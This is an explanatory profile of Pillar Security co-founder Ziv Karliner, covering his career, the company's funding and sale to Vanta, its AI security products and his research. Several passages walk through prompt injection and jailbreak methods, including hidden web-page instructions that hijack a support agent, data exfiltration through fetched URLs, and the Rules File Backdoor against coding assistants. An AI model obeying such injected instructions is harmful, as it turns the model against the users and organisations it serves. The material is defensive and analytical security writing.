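# Ziv Karliner, co-founder of Pillar Security

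## Who is Ziv Karliner, and what did he do before Pillar Security?

Ziv Karliner is an Israeli cybersecurity researcher and engineer. CTech reported that he and Dor Sarig founded Pillar Security in October 2023 to protect software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The software security non-profit OWASP (2026) listed him as the company's chief technology officer in the programme for its June conference.

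### The career on record

Almost everything public about Karliner's earlier career comes from two short biographies. Pillar Security credits him with "foundational work in the Israeli intelligence forces" and with contributions to two security companies, IBM Trusteer and Aqua Security. The company says he has more than a decade of experience, with expertise in financial cybercrime, cloud security and software supply chain security. According to the speaker biography OWASP published, he has led research and engineering efforts in those three fields and in application security.

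The second biography is probably no more independent than the first, because conference organisers normally print what speakers send them. Press coverage adds little. *Cyber Startup Pillar Security Raises $9M in Seed Funding to Defend AI*, an article about the company's first announced funding, describes him only as coming "from Israeli intelligence and IBM".

Neither biography gives a date, job title or named project for any of the three employers, and web searches turn up no research post, talk, patent or interview under his name from before October 2023. The history of Trusteer and Aqua therefore shows which problems he worked near, but not what he did to solve them.

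### IBM Trusteer and financial cybercrime

Mickey Boodaei and Rakesh Loonkar founded Trusteer in Israel in 2006, according to Wikipedia's *Trusteer*. In August 2013, IBM announced that it would buy the company for an undisclosed sum and set up a cybersecurity laboratory in Israel with more than 200 Trusteer and IBM researchers and developers (IBM, 2013). The laboratory's work was to include malware, application security and financial crime. Trusteer's customers were mostly banks, but much of what it sold protected the banks' own customers, because the fraud it dealt with begins on a home or office computer that a criminal has already infected.

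Criminals who control such a computer have two main ways to get at the money, and the simpler one is to steal the login. IBM described versions of two malware families, Tinba and Tilon, that show a fake banking page in the victim's browser and block the real one. The criminal collects the password that the customer types into the fake page. Because the customer never opens a session with the bank, the bank's systems have nothing unusual to detect.

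The other way is to let the customer log in and then misuse the session. Maor (2013) reported that Trusteer's researchers had found a variant of Zeus, a banking malware, that altered the pages customers saw and made transactions in their name. The money went to mule accounts, whose holders pass stolen funds along. The bank sees the right customer log in with the right password on the usual computer, but the customer did not intend the payment.

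Trusteer sold Rapport, a program that ran on the bank customer's computer, and Pinpoint Detect, which worked from the bank's side. Rapport could stop malware from installing itself, capturing credentials or tampering with a transaction in progress, according to The Paypers' *Cape Cod Five selects Trusteer to protect customer accounts from malware*. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Stopping Hackers With Behavioral Biometrics* (2016) explains that Pinpoint Detect tracked how a visitor moved the mouse and how quickly they answered questions, on the theory that a thief with the correct password still behaves differently from the account's owner.

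The problem persists. In June, *IBM Issues Warning on ‘Well-Camouflaged’ Bank Malware That’s Draining Login Credentials* (Emem, 2026) reported that IBM had found UnregStealer, a banking trojan aimed at Latin American banks. It poses as a Chrome extension, and victims install it because they believe they are updating a security certificate.

### Aqua Security, the cloud and the supply chain

Aqua Security works with companies that build and run software. It calls itself a "cloud native" security provider, a term that refers to programs that developers split into many small packages, called containers, and run on rented machines. A management system, most often Kubernetes, starts the containers, connects them and replaces them when they fail, so anyone who controls that system controls everything that runs under it.

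Many cloud break-ins need no clever exploit because the owner has left something open. Aqua Security's *Kubernetes Exposed* describes clusters (groups of machines under one Kubernetes system) that anyone on the internet could reach, belonging to organisations in sectors including finance, aerospace and industry. Some owners had given privileges to anonymous visitors. Others had unknowingly exposed the whole cluster through the settings they used to start a routine connection tool. Attackers find such systems with search engines that index internet-connected machines.

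Software supply chain security deals with the outside code, models, tools and configuration that a program depends on. A modern application may pull in hundreds of components written by people its developers have never met. Aqua Security bought Argon, a specialist in the field, in December 2021 to cover software from the writing of the code, through the automated build, to the running program (Aqua Security, 2021). Aqua later released Chain-Bench, a free tool that checks a company's development systems against guidance Aqua had helped the Center for Internet Security write.

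Soon after the purchase, Aqua Security (2022) reported on a six-month study of customers by Argon's staff. They found that attackers favoured exploiting weaknesses or planting code in open-source components, compromising build systems, and tampering with code. According to the announcement's headline, attacks more than tripled in 2021, but its text gives growth of more than 300%, which would mean they more than quadrupled. Aqua sells protection against these attacks, so either figure is better evidence of what the company was worried about than of the true rate.

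Aqua later suffered the same kind of attack. On 19 March 2026, attackers compromised the company's build system and used stolen credentials to publish backdoored versions of Trivy, its widely used vulnerability scanner, according to Lechner (2026). *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) reports that the attackers also posed as the project's maintainers and redirected existing version labels to malicious code. Development teams that requested a version they already trusted ran the attackers' code instead. Karliner was at Pillar by then and had no reported connection with the incident.

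### The basic ideas, in one support assistant

The remaining field, application security, deals with flaws in a program's own code. A classic example is SQL injection, which exploits SQL, a language for querying databases. Some websites paste whatever a visitor types in the search box into a database command. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a product name, the database runs it. The flaw is that the program mixes data with instructions, and understanding it is the easiest way to start understanding the newer problems that Pillar works on.

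An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply to answer users or to act. For example, when a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a parcel has not arrived, the shop's program sends that message to a language model, along with the shop's instructions and the customer's order history, and shows the customer the model's reply.

The shop then gives the assistant two tools, one that opens web pages and one that updates support tickets. Now the model can output a request to open the courier's tracking page. The program opens the page, adds its text to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model, which may then output a request to mark the ticket "delayed". This repeats until the job is finished. These tools make the assistant an AI agent, an LLM application that can call tools to pursue a goal over several steps.

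The shop's instructions, the customer's message and the courier's page all reach the model as text. Models learn in training to give some of that text more authority than the rest, but they do not do so reliably. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A customer might type that the shop's rules have changed and that the assistant should approve a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the instruction in content that the model will read later, such as a product page or a review, and a customer who asks an honest question about that product sets off the attack. Researchers have begun to measure how common indirect prompt injection is outside the laboratory, and the programme of a June 2026 meeting at Stanford (2026) included a study of its prevalence, techniques and aims "in the wild".

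A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. For example, a visitor might jailbreak the shop's support assistant by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The visitor gets what he asked for, and the shop's tickets are unaffected. In an indirect prompt injection, the customer is usually a bystander or a victim, and the harmful act may be one that no safety rule covers, since the assistant is meant to update tickets.

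The shop can defend itself in several ways. One is red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do. Testers could plant instructions on a copy of a product page and see which tickets change. Another is a guardrail, a check that inspects a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls while it runs and can block them. A guardrail might scan each web page for hidden commands, or refuse to update any ticket that does not belong to the customer in the conversation. Restricting ticket updates is much more reliable than scanning pages, because it does not depend on recognising an attack in ordinary language.

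A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The shop could run the assistant's browser on an isolated machine with no route to the payroll system, so a malicious page could not reach it through the browser. But the assistant is useless without the ticket tool, so the sandbox has to allow access to it, and an injected instruction can still misuse that tool.

### Old problems in the new example

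Karliner's biographies do not connect his earlier fields with the weaknesses of AI agents. He comes closest in the description of a hands-on workshop that OWASP scheduled for 26 June 2026, with him and three Pillar colleagues as speakers. According to the description, the most dangerous attacks use the model to reach the traditional targets of application security, and prompt injection "becomes a path to SQL injection". The other comparisons here, with the supply chain, stolen credentials and bank fraud, are this report's interpretation of his career, not his own argument.

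The workshop's point applies to the support assistant. An attacker could get the model to search the tickets for a phrase that contains a database command. If the ticket tool pastes the phrase into its query, the database runs the command, as it would have with the old search box. The workshop also covers server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. An assistant that opens web pages on request is well suited to this attack. Programmers can dependably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable separation, so the assistant could still follow strangers' instructions after the shop fixes its ticket tool.

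Hazout (2026), who spoke at the same conference and has no stated link to Pillar, took a similar view of agents that browse the web, arguing that attacks from the early days of web security may be returning, with agents carrying them out in place of users. Hazout argued that asking a human to approve each step causes fatigue without fixing the flaw, and that it is better to confine each agent to one site and isolate it strictly.

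The risk from untrusted dependencies carries over almost unchanged. The shop did not write the model, the component that turns web pages into plain text, or the connector to the ticket system. An attacker would not need to fool the model, because a poisoned update to the connector would run with all of the assistant's access, as the poisoned Trivy releases ran inside the systems of the teams that used them.

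The assistant also holds a credential that lets it change tickets, and a thief who copies it can change them too. Sessionize's *The Critical Four*, a talk abstract based on OWASP's 2026 list for agents, attributes most real incidents to four risks, including "Identity & Privilege Abuse", but gives no figures. Conversations with an assistant are also worth stealing. Two researchers at the security company OX Security told the organisers of the OWASP conference that they had found two Chrome extensions, with more than 900,000 users in total, that sent out people's browsing history and their chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. UnregStealer uses a similar method to steal different data.

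The most instructive parallel is fraud by impersonation. When the Zeus variant moved money, the bank saw a genuine customer in a genuine session. When a web page hijacks the support assistant, the ticket system records a permitted change from the assistant's genuine account. Checking the password again would not help in either case. Trusteer responded by looking at behaviour, but an agent has no mouse movements to watch, so the shop would have to compare each action with what the customer had asked for. The attacker's job is also easier in one respect, because Zeus first had to get onto the victim's computer, whereas an injected instruction only has to be somewhere the assistant will read it.

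Cloud security has more to do with the machines that run the assistant than with the assistant itself. At the same OWASP conference, researchers from Oligo Security were due to describe a campaign against Ray, a system that many companies use to run AI workloads across clusters of computers. The researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray endpoints exposed to the internet. The attackers had used compromised clusters to mine cryptocurrency and spread from one cluster to the next through Ray's management features.

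## How was Pillar Security founded and funded, and what is Karliner's role now?

CTech dates the founding to October 2023, and Preqin's *Pillar Security Inc*, a profile in an investment database, also gives 2023. SecurityWeek wrote in April 2025 that Karliner and Dor Sarig had founded the company "last October", which would normally mean October 2024. That is too late, because Pillar Security's list of its own posts and press coverage begins on 4 January 2024 and has 28 entries from before October of that year, two of them articles from CTech.

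According to Pillar Security's "about" page, *Securing Software in the Intelligence Age*, Sarig has a background in offensive security (finding weaknesses by attacking systems), product development and research. He worked with Israel's Ministry of Defense and led teams at the security companies Perimeter81 and Cymulate.

### Eighteen months before the first announced funding

Sarig was the company's public voice at first. He alone signed 23 of the 28 early entries, which include introductions to prompt injection and jailbreaks and commentary on new standards and laws. Karliner's name first appears in August 2024, on an announcement of a partnership with Portkey, another AI company. Sarig may have explained the company to customers while Karliner built the technology, but bylines are weak evidence of who did what.

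In May 2024, seven months after the founding, Sarig published a post on lessons from "securing over 1,000 GenAI apps". Pillar had only about ten employees a year later, so its work on most of those apps was probably automated and fairly light.

In late 2024 the company listed its product on the Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) marketplaces. Customers can buy there through their existing cloud accounts, which spares them some of the work of approving a new supplier. For a little-known startup, that can matter as much as the publicity. In February 2025 Pillar announced a place in a cybersecurity accelerator, a support programme for startups, run by AWS and the security company CrowdStrike.

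Karliner published his best-known research, on a weakness in GitHub Copilot and Cursor, on 18 March 2025. Both tools write code for programmers. The Hacker News and SC Media covered the research the same day, and Pillar announced its funding four weeks later. Startups usually agree a round with investors well before they announce it, so the coverage probably helped the announcement more than the fundraising.

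### The $9 million seed round

On 16 April 2025 Pillar announced a $9 million seed round led by Shield Capital, an American venture capital firm that favours technology with both commercial and national-security uses. Golden Ventures and Ground Up Ventures also invested. Elias Manousos spoke for Shield Capital in the announcement.

Pillar had bases in Tel Aviv and Miami, and planned to grow from 10 employees to 30. If each employee cost roughly $200,000 a year, a staff of 30 would spend $9 million in 18 months. The money would probably have lasted longer than that, because hiring takes time and Pillar had some customers, but a company in this position would normally expect to need more money or a buyer within two or three years.

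Pillar had not announced a second round as of mid-October 2026. Startups sometimes raise money without announcing it, so the $9 million Pillar has made public may not be all it has raised.

### Hiring after the round

Pillar Security announced on 20 August 2025 that Jenna Raby had joined its executive team. She came from Zero Networks, where the company credited her with fivefold revenue growth in her first year, and had earlier spent nearly a decade running sales at RiskIQ, a threat intelligence company that Microsoft later bought. In September, Brandon Dixon became a strategic adviser. He had co-founded PassiveTotal, which RiskIQ bought, and then led the launch of Microsoft's Security Copilot, according to Pillar Security (2025).

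Both had therefore been close to the sale of a security startup, and Raby had also advised young security companies before they were acquired. Such experience is common among senior people in an industry where large companies regularly buy small ones, so it does not show that Pillar was already planning a sale.

New people also took over Pillar's research. Ariel Fogel, Dan Lisichkin and Eilon Cohen first signed posts between July and December 2025, and they wrote nearly all of the vulnerability reports that Pillar published in 2026. After the March 2025 research, Karliner signed or co-signed ten more posts through October 2026. These were product announcements and opinion pieces, and Pillar filed none of them under research. This is consistent with a move from finding flaws himself to managing the people who do.

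Pillar announced a partnership with the cloud security company Wiz in March 2026. In July, *Pillar Security Named as a 2026 Gartner® Cool Vendor* (Karliner and Sarig, 2026) cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would rise from $25.9 billion to $51.3 billion during 2026 and reach $86 billion in 2027. It also cited a Gartner survey in which only 14% of software engineering teams had advanced skills in AI security or platform engineering. These figures suggest why a larger company might prefer buying a team like Pillar's to assembling one, though a vendor has good reason to quote them and market forecasts are often wrong.

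### The sale to Vanta

Karliner and Sarig announced the sale on 9 November 2026, in a post titled *Vanta to Acquire Pillar Security: Building Trust in AI, Together*.

Vanta, a San Francisco company, sells software for governance, risk and compliance (GRC). Businesses need such software when they want to sell to other businesses. For instance, a hospital considering a new scheduling program will ask the supplier to prove that it protects patient data. The supplier usually provides a report or certificate from an independent auditor who has checked its practices against a published standard.

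Companies used to spend weeks preparing for such an audit, collecting screenshots and filling in spreadsheets to show, for example, that every laptop was encrypted and that former employees had lost their access. Vanta's software connects to the systems that hold this information and checks them continuously. The customer can see which requirements it fails, and the auditor gets the evidence in one place.

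SecurityWeek's *GRC Firm Vanta Raises $150 Million at $4.15 Billion Valuation* put Vanta's total funding since 2021 at $504 million, 56 times what Pillar announced. In April, Lazarus (2026) reported in *Vanta hits $300 million ARR as ‘shadow AI’ explodes across corporate America* that Vanta's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had reached $300 million. Vanta claimed more than 15,000 customers in March and more than 20,000 by November.

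Vanta had bought an Israeli company before. In July 2025 it acquired Riskey, which monitors the security of a company's suppliers and their suppliers, according to Mergr's *Vanta Acquires Riskey*.

Some databases, including Preqin's, confuse Pillar with an Ontario concierge-security firm of the same name, which Scarlet Security & Risk Group bought in December 2025.

#### Why a compliance company would want Pillar

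The "shadow AI" in the headline of Lazarus's article means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Lazarus described staff signing up for ChatGPT, Claude or Cursor while the security team either does not know or cannot keep up. This is awkward for a compliance company, because a customer cannot show that it controls tools it has never listed. Pillar's product includes an inventory of the AI systems an organisation uses, so it could supply that list.

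The reason given in November was to enforce customers' AI policies. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Vanta Wants ‘Black Belt Ninjas In Security And GRC’* that Pillar's runtime protection and adversarial testing would link a customer's policies to guardrails that control what the customer's agents do.

For example, suppose the online shop has a written policy that its support assistant may change only the ticket of the customer it is talking to. Compliance software can record the policy, who approved it and when they last reviewed it, but the assistant can still change the wrong ticket. A guardrail can block that change, and red teamers can test the guardrail by trying to get a forbidden change past it. The shop can then give the auditor the test results as evidence that the policy works.

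How well the combination works will depend on the policy. A guardrail can enforce the limit on ticket changes far more reliably than a policy that the assistant must ignore instructions hidden in web pages, yet a compliance dashboard might show both as passing. Vanta's customers would need to know which of their policies a guardrail can reliably enforce and which it can only help with.

Pillar gains a way to reach customers. Vanta has partners in more than 40 countries and launched a new programme for them the day after the announcement. Fairfield reported that larger partners could build services around AI governance, a market that Pillar's sales team could hardly have covered alone.

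#### Whether the deal has closed

The two accounts differ on whether the sale is complete. The founders wrote in their title that Vanta is "to acquire" Pillar, which usually means a sale has been agreed but not completed. A day later, Fairfield wrote that Vanta had announced it "acquired" the company. The founders' wording is the better guide because Fairfield's article is about the partner programme and mentions Pillar only in its closing lines, so the sale was probably still pending on 9 November. Fairfield gives no price or completion date, and does not say what Karliner and Sarig will do at Vanta.

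### Chief technology officer or chief executive?

Karliner's title before the sale is also unclear. OWASP's programme for its June 2026 conference listed him as chief technology officer. But a July 2026 copy of Pillar Security's "about" page contains two sets of biographies. One lists Sarig as chief executive and Karliner as chief technology officer, while the other lists Karliner as chief executive and Sarig as chief product officer.

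The set of biographies that lists Karliner as chief executive is probably the newer one. Each biography appears twice in the page's text. In that set, the second copy of Karliner's biography still lists him as chief technology officer, and the second copy of Sarig's still lists him as chief executive. The other set's titles are consistent. The most likely explanation is that someone duplicated the older biographies and changed only some of the titles.

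If the founders did exchange roles, they probably did so between September 2025, when a company announcement still called Sarig chief executive, and July 2026. The OWASP listing is only a rough guide to the timing, because speakers often submit their biographies months before a conference and organisers rarely update them. The second set may instead have been a draft for a change that never happened. No dated announcement of a change has been found.

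Karliner was therefore either chief technology officer or chief executive when Vanta announced the purchase, and the page's leftover text makes chief executive somewhat more likely. The sale may change his title again, since heads of acquired companies often become managers at the buyer.

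## What does Pillar Security's product do, and what evidence is there that it works?

Pillar sells a platform that finds the AI systems an organisation uses, attacks them to test them, blocks dangerous actions while the systems are running, and attacks them again to check the fixes. Pillar has explained this process in some detail, but nearly all the public evidence that the platform works comes from the company and its customers. AWS Marketplace lists the platform at $175,000 for a 12-month contract, and the price rises with the number of units a customer buys.

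### Inventory and risk scores

Pillar starts by scanning an organisation's source code, its employees' computers and the build systems that turn its code into finished programs. From these scans it produces an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), an inventory of the models, prompts, tools and datasets that the organisation uses. For the online shop's support assistant, the AI-BOM should list the language model, the shop's instructions to it, the order histories it can access, and the tools that open web pages and update tickets.

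An inventory is most useful when a component turns out to have a flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) lists rapid response to newly discovered vulnerabilities as one purpose of AI-BOMs. If researchers found a flaw in the component that turns web pages into text, the shop could look up which of its systems use it.

In *AI broke the security model. Pillar wants to fix it*, Sarig told the local news site Refresh Miami that Pillar had scanned more than 30,000 code repositories in a trial at a large American company and found 8,000 models and 400 AI systems that the security team had not known about. Those numbers suggest that the scanner finds a lot, but they don't measure how much it misses.

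An inventory can also list every AI component and still miss a risk inside one of them. Feldman (2025) writes in *Not All AI BOMs Are Created Equal*, a post on Pillar's blog, that most AI-BOMs record the names, versions and vendors of models. His example is an entry that reads "customer support chatbot" for a chatbot whose instructions contain a secret code for authorising refunds. Pillar therefore scans instructions and tool definitions as well.

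Scanners can miss malicious files too. Feldman describes how researchers in 2025 got malicious model files past PickleScan, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face uses to check files. The files still ran the attacker's code when loaded.

Pillar then combines the inventory with information about the business to give each asset a risk score, so the security team knows what to fix first. Karliner and Sarig do not explain how it calculates the score. Feldman recommends looking for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The shop's assistant has all three. It reads order histories and strangers' web pages, and it could leak an order history by putting it in the address of a page it opens. A score can be wrong if the scan missed a permission, and it goes out of date when someone gives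 the assistant a new tool.

### Attacking the assistant

RedGraph, Pillar's automated red-teaming product for AI agents, tests what the inventory has found. According to *Pillar Security Unveils RedGraph* (Sarig and Karliner, 2025), it needs only an agent's web address or a login, and it uses the agent through a browser, as a customer would. RedGraph maps which agents can call which tools and which data they can read. Then it attacks over several turns of conversation, changing tactics when something blocks it.

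In the shop's case, RedGraph could prompt the assistant to open a tracking page that the testers control. The page contains hidden instructions to close another customer's ticket. If the ticket closes, the shop's programmers get a transcript, a video and a log of what the assistant did. The log matters because an assistant's output can report that a ticket was closed when it was not.

*Pillar launches Red Graph Suite* (Sarig, 2026) describes a test on a helpdesk agent that gives some idea of what the tool can do. The tool achieved 15 of its 17 goals, which included running commands on the host machine and leaking internal data through a fetched web page. It then pursued the same goals against later releases, six versions in all, and found that some defences had failed again after a fix. But Sarig does not identify the agent or explain how well its owners had protected it, and even a mediocre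 tester could achieve 15 of 17 goals against a weak agent.

Sarig and Karliner also wrote that "if there's a way in, RedGraph will find it". A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but no test can guarantee finding one whenever it exists, because a failed attack shows only that the attempt did not work.

### Guardrails and retests

The findings go to Pillar's guardrails, which can block an action, log it, or mask sensitive data. Pillar Security's *AI Threat Research & Intelligence* includes a diagram of an agent very similar to the shop's assistant. The agent has four tools for tickets and troubleshooting and a fifth, "fetch_website", that opens web pages. Pillar identifies "fetch_website" as the root cause of prompt injection because it brings in text from untrusted pages. Pillar suggests isolating that text and letting the tool open only trusted domains.

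The shop could allow only the courier's site, which would stop an attacker from using a page on any other site. It would not stop an attacker who types into the chat or gets text onto the courier's own pages, perhaps in a delivery note. Isolating the text may not fully stop an attack through a delivery note either, so the shop would still need its limit on ticket updates.

Guardrails that try to recognise attacks can miss an attack because its wording is new, or block an honest customer. Pillar calls its guardrails self-improving because they adjust to RedGraph's findings and to live traffic, but an adjustment that reduces one kind of error often increases the other.

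RedGraph then repeats its attacks on the new version and labels each goal as stable, newly found, hardened or regressed. Regular retests make sense because an assistant's behaviour can change when someone edits its instructions or the supplier updates the model. The weakness is that Pillar finds the attack, supplies the defence and judges whether it worked. A guardrail could stop the attacks RedGraph tends to try and still be open to others, so the shop should sometimes hire testers who are independent of Pillar.

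### From LLM applications to coding agents

Pillar began by securing software like the shop's assistant. In January 2025, Pillar Security's *Pillar for AI Development* offered to map and attack a customer's AI applications. CTech still described the business as "AI application protection" when it reported the seed round that April.

In February 2026 Karliner announced a product for coding agents, which are AI agents that read, write and run code on a developer's machine or in a company's build system. Karliner's *Introducing: Pillar For AI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor can read a developer's files, run commands and connect to live databases with stored passwords. The support assistant can damage tickets, but a hijacked coding agent could do almost anything the developer can.

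Pillar scans each computer for these agents and for risky settings, such as permission to run commands without asking. It also learns how each agent normally behaves and raises an alert when, for example, one opens many password files in quick succession. Trusteer similarly looked for thieves by their mouse movements. But developers' work varies a lot from week to week, so unusual behaviour may be a poor sign of an attack.

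In May 2026 the company extended the product to build systems. Some companies let a comment on a proposed code change start a coding agent, so anyone who can comment can try to give it orders. Pillar scans for agents that strangers can trigger and for agents with too much power, and it can block an agent that tries to change protected code. Sarig and Cohen acknowledge in *Introducing: Pillar for Agentic CI/CD* (2026) that scanning has a limit, because the model chooses which password to use only once it is running.

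### The SAIL framework

SAIL (Secure AI Lifecycle) is Pillar's published framework for securing AI systems from planning to operation. Sarig and Karliner (2025) launched it that July in *Introducing the SAIL Framework*, and Karliner used it later that month to analyse an incident involving Amazon Q. The first version sorted more than 70 risks into seven phases. NHI Mgmt Group's *SAIL framework formalises lifecycle controls for secure AI systems* lists the phases as planning, discovery, posture management (finding weak settings), red teaming, runtime guardrails, safe execution and activity tracing. Smith (2025) reports in *Pillar Security’s Framework Adds to Industry’s Growing AI Security Momentum* that people from more than two dozen companies contributed, including AT&T, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

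Version 2.0 came out in July 2026. According to *Introducing SAIL 2.0 Framework* (Balzam and Yakir, 2026), it kept the seven phases but rewrote them for agents and raised the number of risks to 91. It also groups agents and their parts by whether they are found in code and build systems, on cloud platforms, or on employees' computers. The last phase now covers retiring agents. If the shop replaces its assistant but forgets to cancel the old one's login, an account that nobody is watching can still change tickets.

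A security team could use SAIL as a checklist without buying anything. But four of its phases (discovery, posture, red teaming and runtime controls) closely match what Pillar sells. Pillar also suggests using SAIL to write buyers' questions for vendors, and those questions will tend to favor Pillar.

Balzam and Yakir report more than 50,000 downloads of SAIL in their post, but the figure in the questions and answers below it is more than 50,000 security teams. The download figure is more believable, since one team can download a document several times. Neither figure is evidence that SAIL prevents attacks.

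### The 2024 attack study

Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI* (October 2024), now mainly of historical interest, drew on three months of records from more than 2,000 AI applications in live use. It found that 20% of jailbreak attempts got past an application's guardrails and that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data. Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* (2024) reported that the average attack took 42 seconds and the shortest took four. Successful attacks needed five exchanges on average.

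Every figure depends on which conversations Pillar counted as attacks, and how it decided is unclear. For example, a crude filter might count a shop customer's harmless message, "ignore that, I meant the other parcel", as a failed jailbreak.

The 90% figure covers only attacks that had already succeeded, although Williams (2024), in *Pillar Security reveals critical GenAI vulnerability risks*, called it a "success rate". If both percentages describe the same attempts, about 18% of attempts leaked data. The most common route was prompt leaking, in which the model outputs the application's instructions. For the shop, that would usually be much less serious than leaking customers' addresses.

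In AppSec Adventures' *State of Attacks on GenAI* (2024), other applications received about four times as many attacks each, on average, as customer service chatbots. The report called the chatbots the most targeted applications because they received 25% of attacks, but they made up 57.6% of the applications studied.

Data from a vendor's customers can show what people try against real applications, which is hard to learn in a laboratory. But companies that buy AI security are not typical, and Pillar can count only the attacks it notices. The ones it misses may well be the most successful, which would make the 20% too low. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, avoided this problem in November 2024 by attacking 17 AI products itself. Researchers who do this know exactly how many attempts they made, but learn little about how often criminals try.

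Newer figures are not directly comparable with Pillar's. CyberDB's *AI Security Vendors Landscape 2026* (2026) reports that testers at the security company Zscaler took a median of 16 minutes to breach a company's AI system. Breaching a whole system is a bigger job than jailbreaking a chatbot, so this does not mean that attacks have become slower. Sarig cites Unit 42's count of 22 prompt injection techniques in live attacks by March 2026, which is better evidence that criminals now use prompt injection than of how often it works.

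### Awards and independent tests

Frost & Sullivan, a research and consulting firm, named Pillar its 2025 Competitive Strategy Leader in generative AI security. The firm considers innovation, market performance and customer care when choosing a winner. Pillar's announcement of the award contains a lot of praise but no test results.

In July 2026 Gartner included Pillar in a report on the "coolest vendor innovations" in AI software security, highlighting RedGraph, the guardrails and SAIL. Another vendor, PointGuard AI, announced that it was in the report too. Pillar's announcement includes Gartner's standard disclaimer that Gartner endorses no vendor and that its research consists of opinions, not facts. Pillar's inclusion shows that Gartner's analysts found its ideas interesting.

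In the analyst firm Latio's *AI Security Market Report*, Berthoty (2025) called Pillar "one clear leader" in protecting AI applications while they run, mainly because it suits developers. He included a picture of Latio's test application inside Pillar's platform, so he had probably seen the product at work. But he published no measurements, and he expressed confidence that a competitor, Operant, "actually works beyond the marketing pages" without saying the same of Pillar. Berthoty also contributed to both versions of SAIL, which makes him a less independent judge. Pillar Security announced in September 2026 that Latio's new report had named it an "AI Security Technical Innovator".

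Customers' praise is even weaker evidence. Tomer Maman, head of security at Similarweb, said in the RedGraph launch post that the product "continuously validates vulnerabilities". Pillar Security's *Runtime Guardrails* includes nearly the same quotation, but says instead that RedGraph helps to "identify critical risks". Companies often edit such quotations with the customer's agreement, but the wording is clearly not a careful report of results.

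A buyer would need to know what share of attacks the guardrails catch and how often they block harmless messages. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other messages would stop 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages. Most shops would switch it off despite its high detection rate.

Neither Pillar's announcements nor Berthoty's report gives these rates, and no independent test of them has turned up, though one may exist. The shop could measure them in a trial by mixing known attacks into a month of recorded conversations and counting how many attacks the guardrail catches and how many harmless messages it blocks. Someone other than Pillar should write the attacks.

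## What has Karliner himself published and argued?

Karliner signed or co-signed 17 posts on Pillar Security's blog between August 2024 and November 2026. Nine are announcements and one is a list of newsletters. The other seven make an argument, and he defended one of them in a podcast interview. His main point, which has hardly changed in that time, is that a company should not rely on a model to police itself and so needs controls outside the model, such as those Pillar sells.

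### Why a model's own defences are not enough

In *Understanding the Default Protection Layers of Generative AI Systems* (2024), Karliner divides an LLM application's default protection into two layers. The model's maker provides the first by choosing the training data and rewarding acceptable answers. The application's developer provides the second by writing instructions, such as a rule that a shop's support assistant may discuss only orders. Karliner argues that jailbreaks and prompt injection can defeat both layers, so a company also needs an AI security platform.

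His examples do not support this very well, because the model refuses in all three of the attempted attacks he describes. In one, a user asks how 18th-century miners made explosives, supposedly for a novel. His evidence that the defences fail is the 20% jailbreak figure from Pillar's 2024 attack study. The conclusion is still reasonable, because both layers depend on the model following its instructions, and an attacker's text may stop it from doing so.

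Karliner returned to the subject after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Brodsky reported in *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue* that a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania found that R1's safety mechanisms struggled. According to headlines, R1 failed 100% of known jailbreak tests, while some research put the failure rates of competing models at 10% or 26%. In *Rethinking AI Security* (2025), which includes no tests of his own, Karliner argued that the gap reflected the range of attacks tested more than the models' security, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. He wrote that no company should use a model without outside protection, just as no security chief would rely on staff training alone to stop fraudulent emails.

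He is right that percentages from different tests are hard to compare. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that the security company Enkrypt AI got harmful content from DeepSeek in 45% of its tests, well short of 100%. But the difference matters when testers try the same attacks on two models. Suppose the shop locks out any user after three failed jailbreaks, and each attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker would have a 27% chance of succeeding before the lockout if 10% of attempts work, and would succeed on the first attempt if all of them do.

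Axios also reported that researchers were finding it harder to jailbreak ChatGPT and Claude than before, which suggests that the makers' own work helps. Anyone who judges a model's defences inadequate after one successful attack should hold Pillar's guardrails to the same standard.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Karliner's best-known research came six weeks later. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (2025), he reported that attackers could use shared configuration files to make the two coding tools produce malicious code without the developer noticing. Pillar called this attack the Rules File Backdoor.

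Pillar reported its findings to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and on 6 March it decided the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent more detail and a demonstration on 7 March, but Cursor repeated its position a day later. Pillar told GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Karliner published the findings on 18 March, six days after Pillar told GitHub. That would normally be very little notice, but neither company had agreed there was anything to fix.

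This chronology comes from Pillar. MSSP Alert's *Novel Attack Technique Weaponizes AI Code Editors* gives the same account of the vendors' position, but it is based on SC Media's coverage of Pillar's report.

GitHub later began showing a warning on files that contain hidden text, starting on 1 May 2025. In The CyberWire's podcast interview *Hiding in plain sight with vibe coding* (2025), Karliner said that GitHub had acted "based on this research". The timing is consistent with this, but only Pillar credits its research for the change. His post also cites earlier work on hidden text, so GitHub may have had other reasons. Pillar reports no later change by Cursor.

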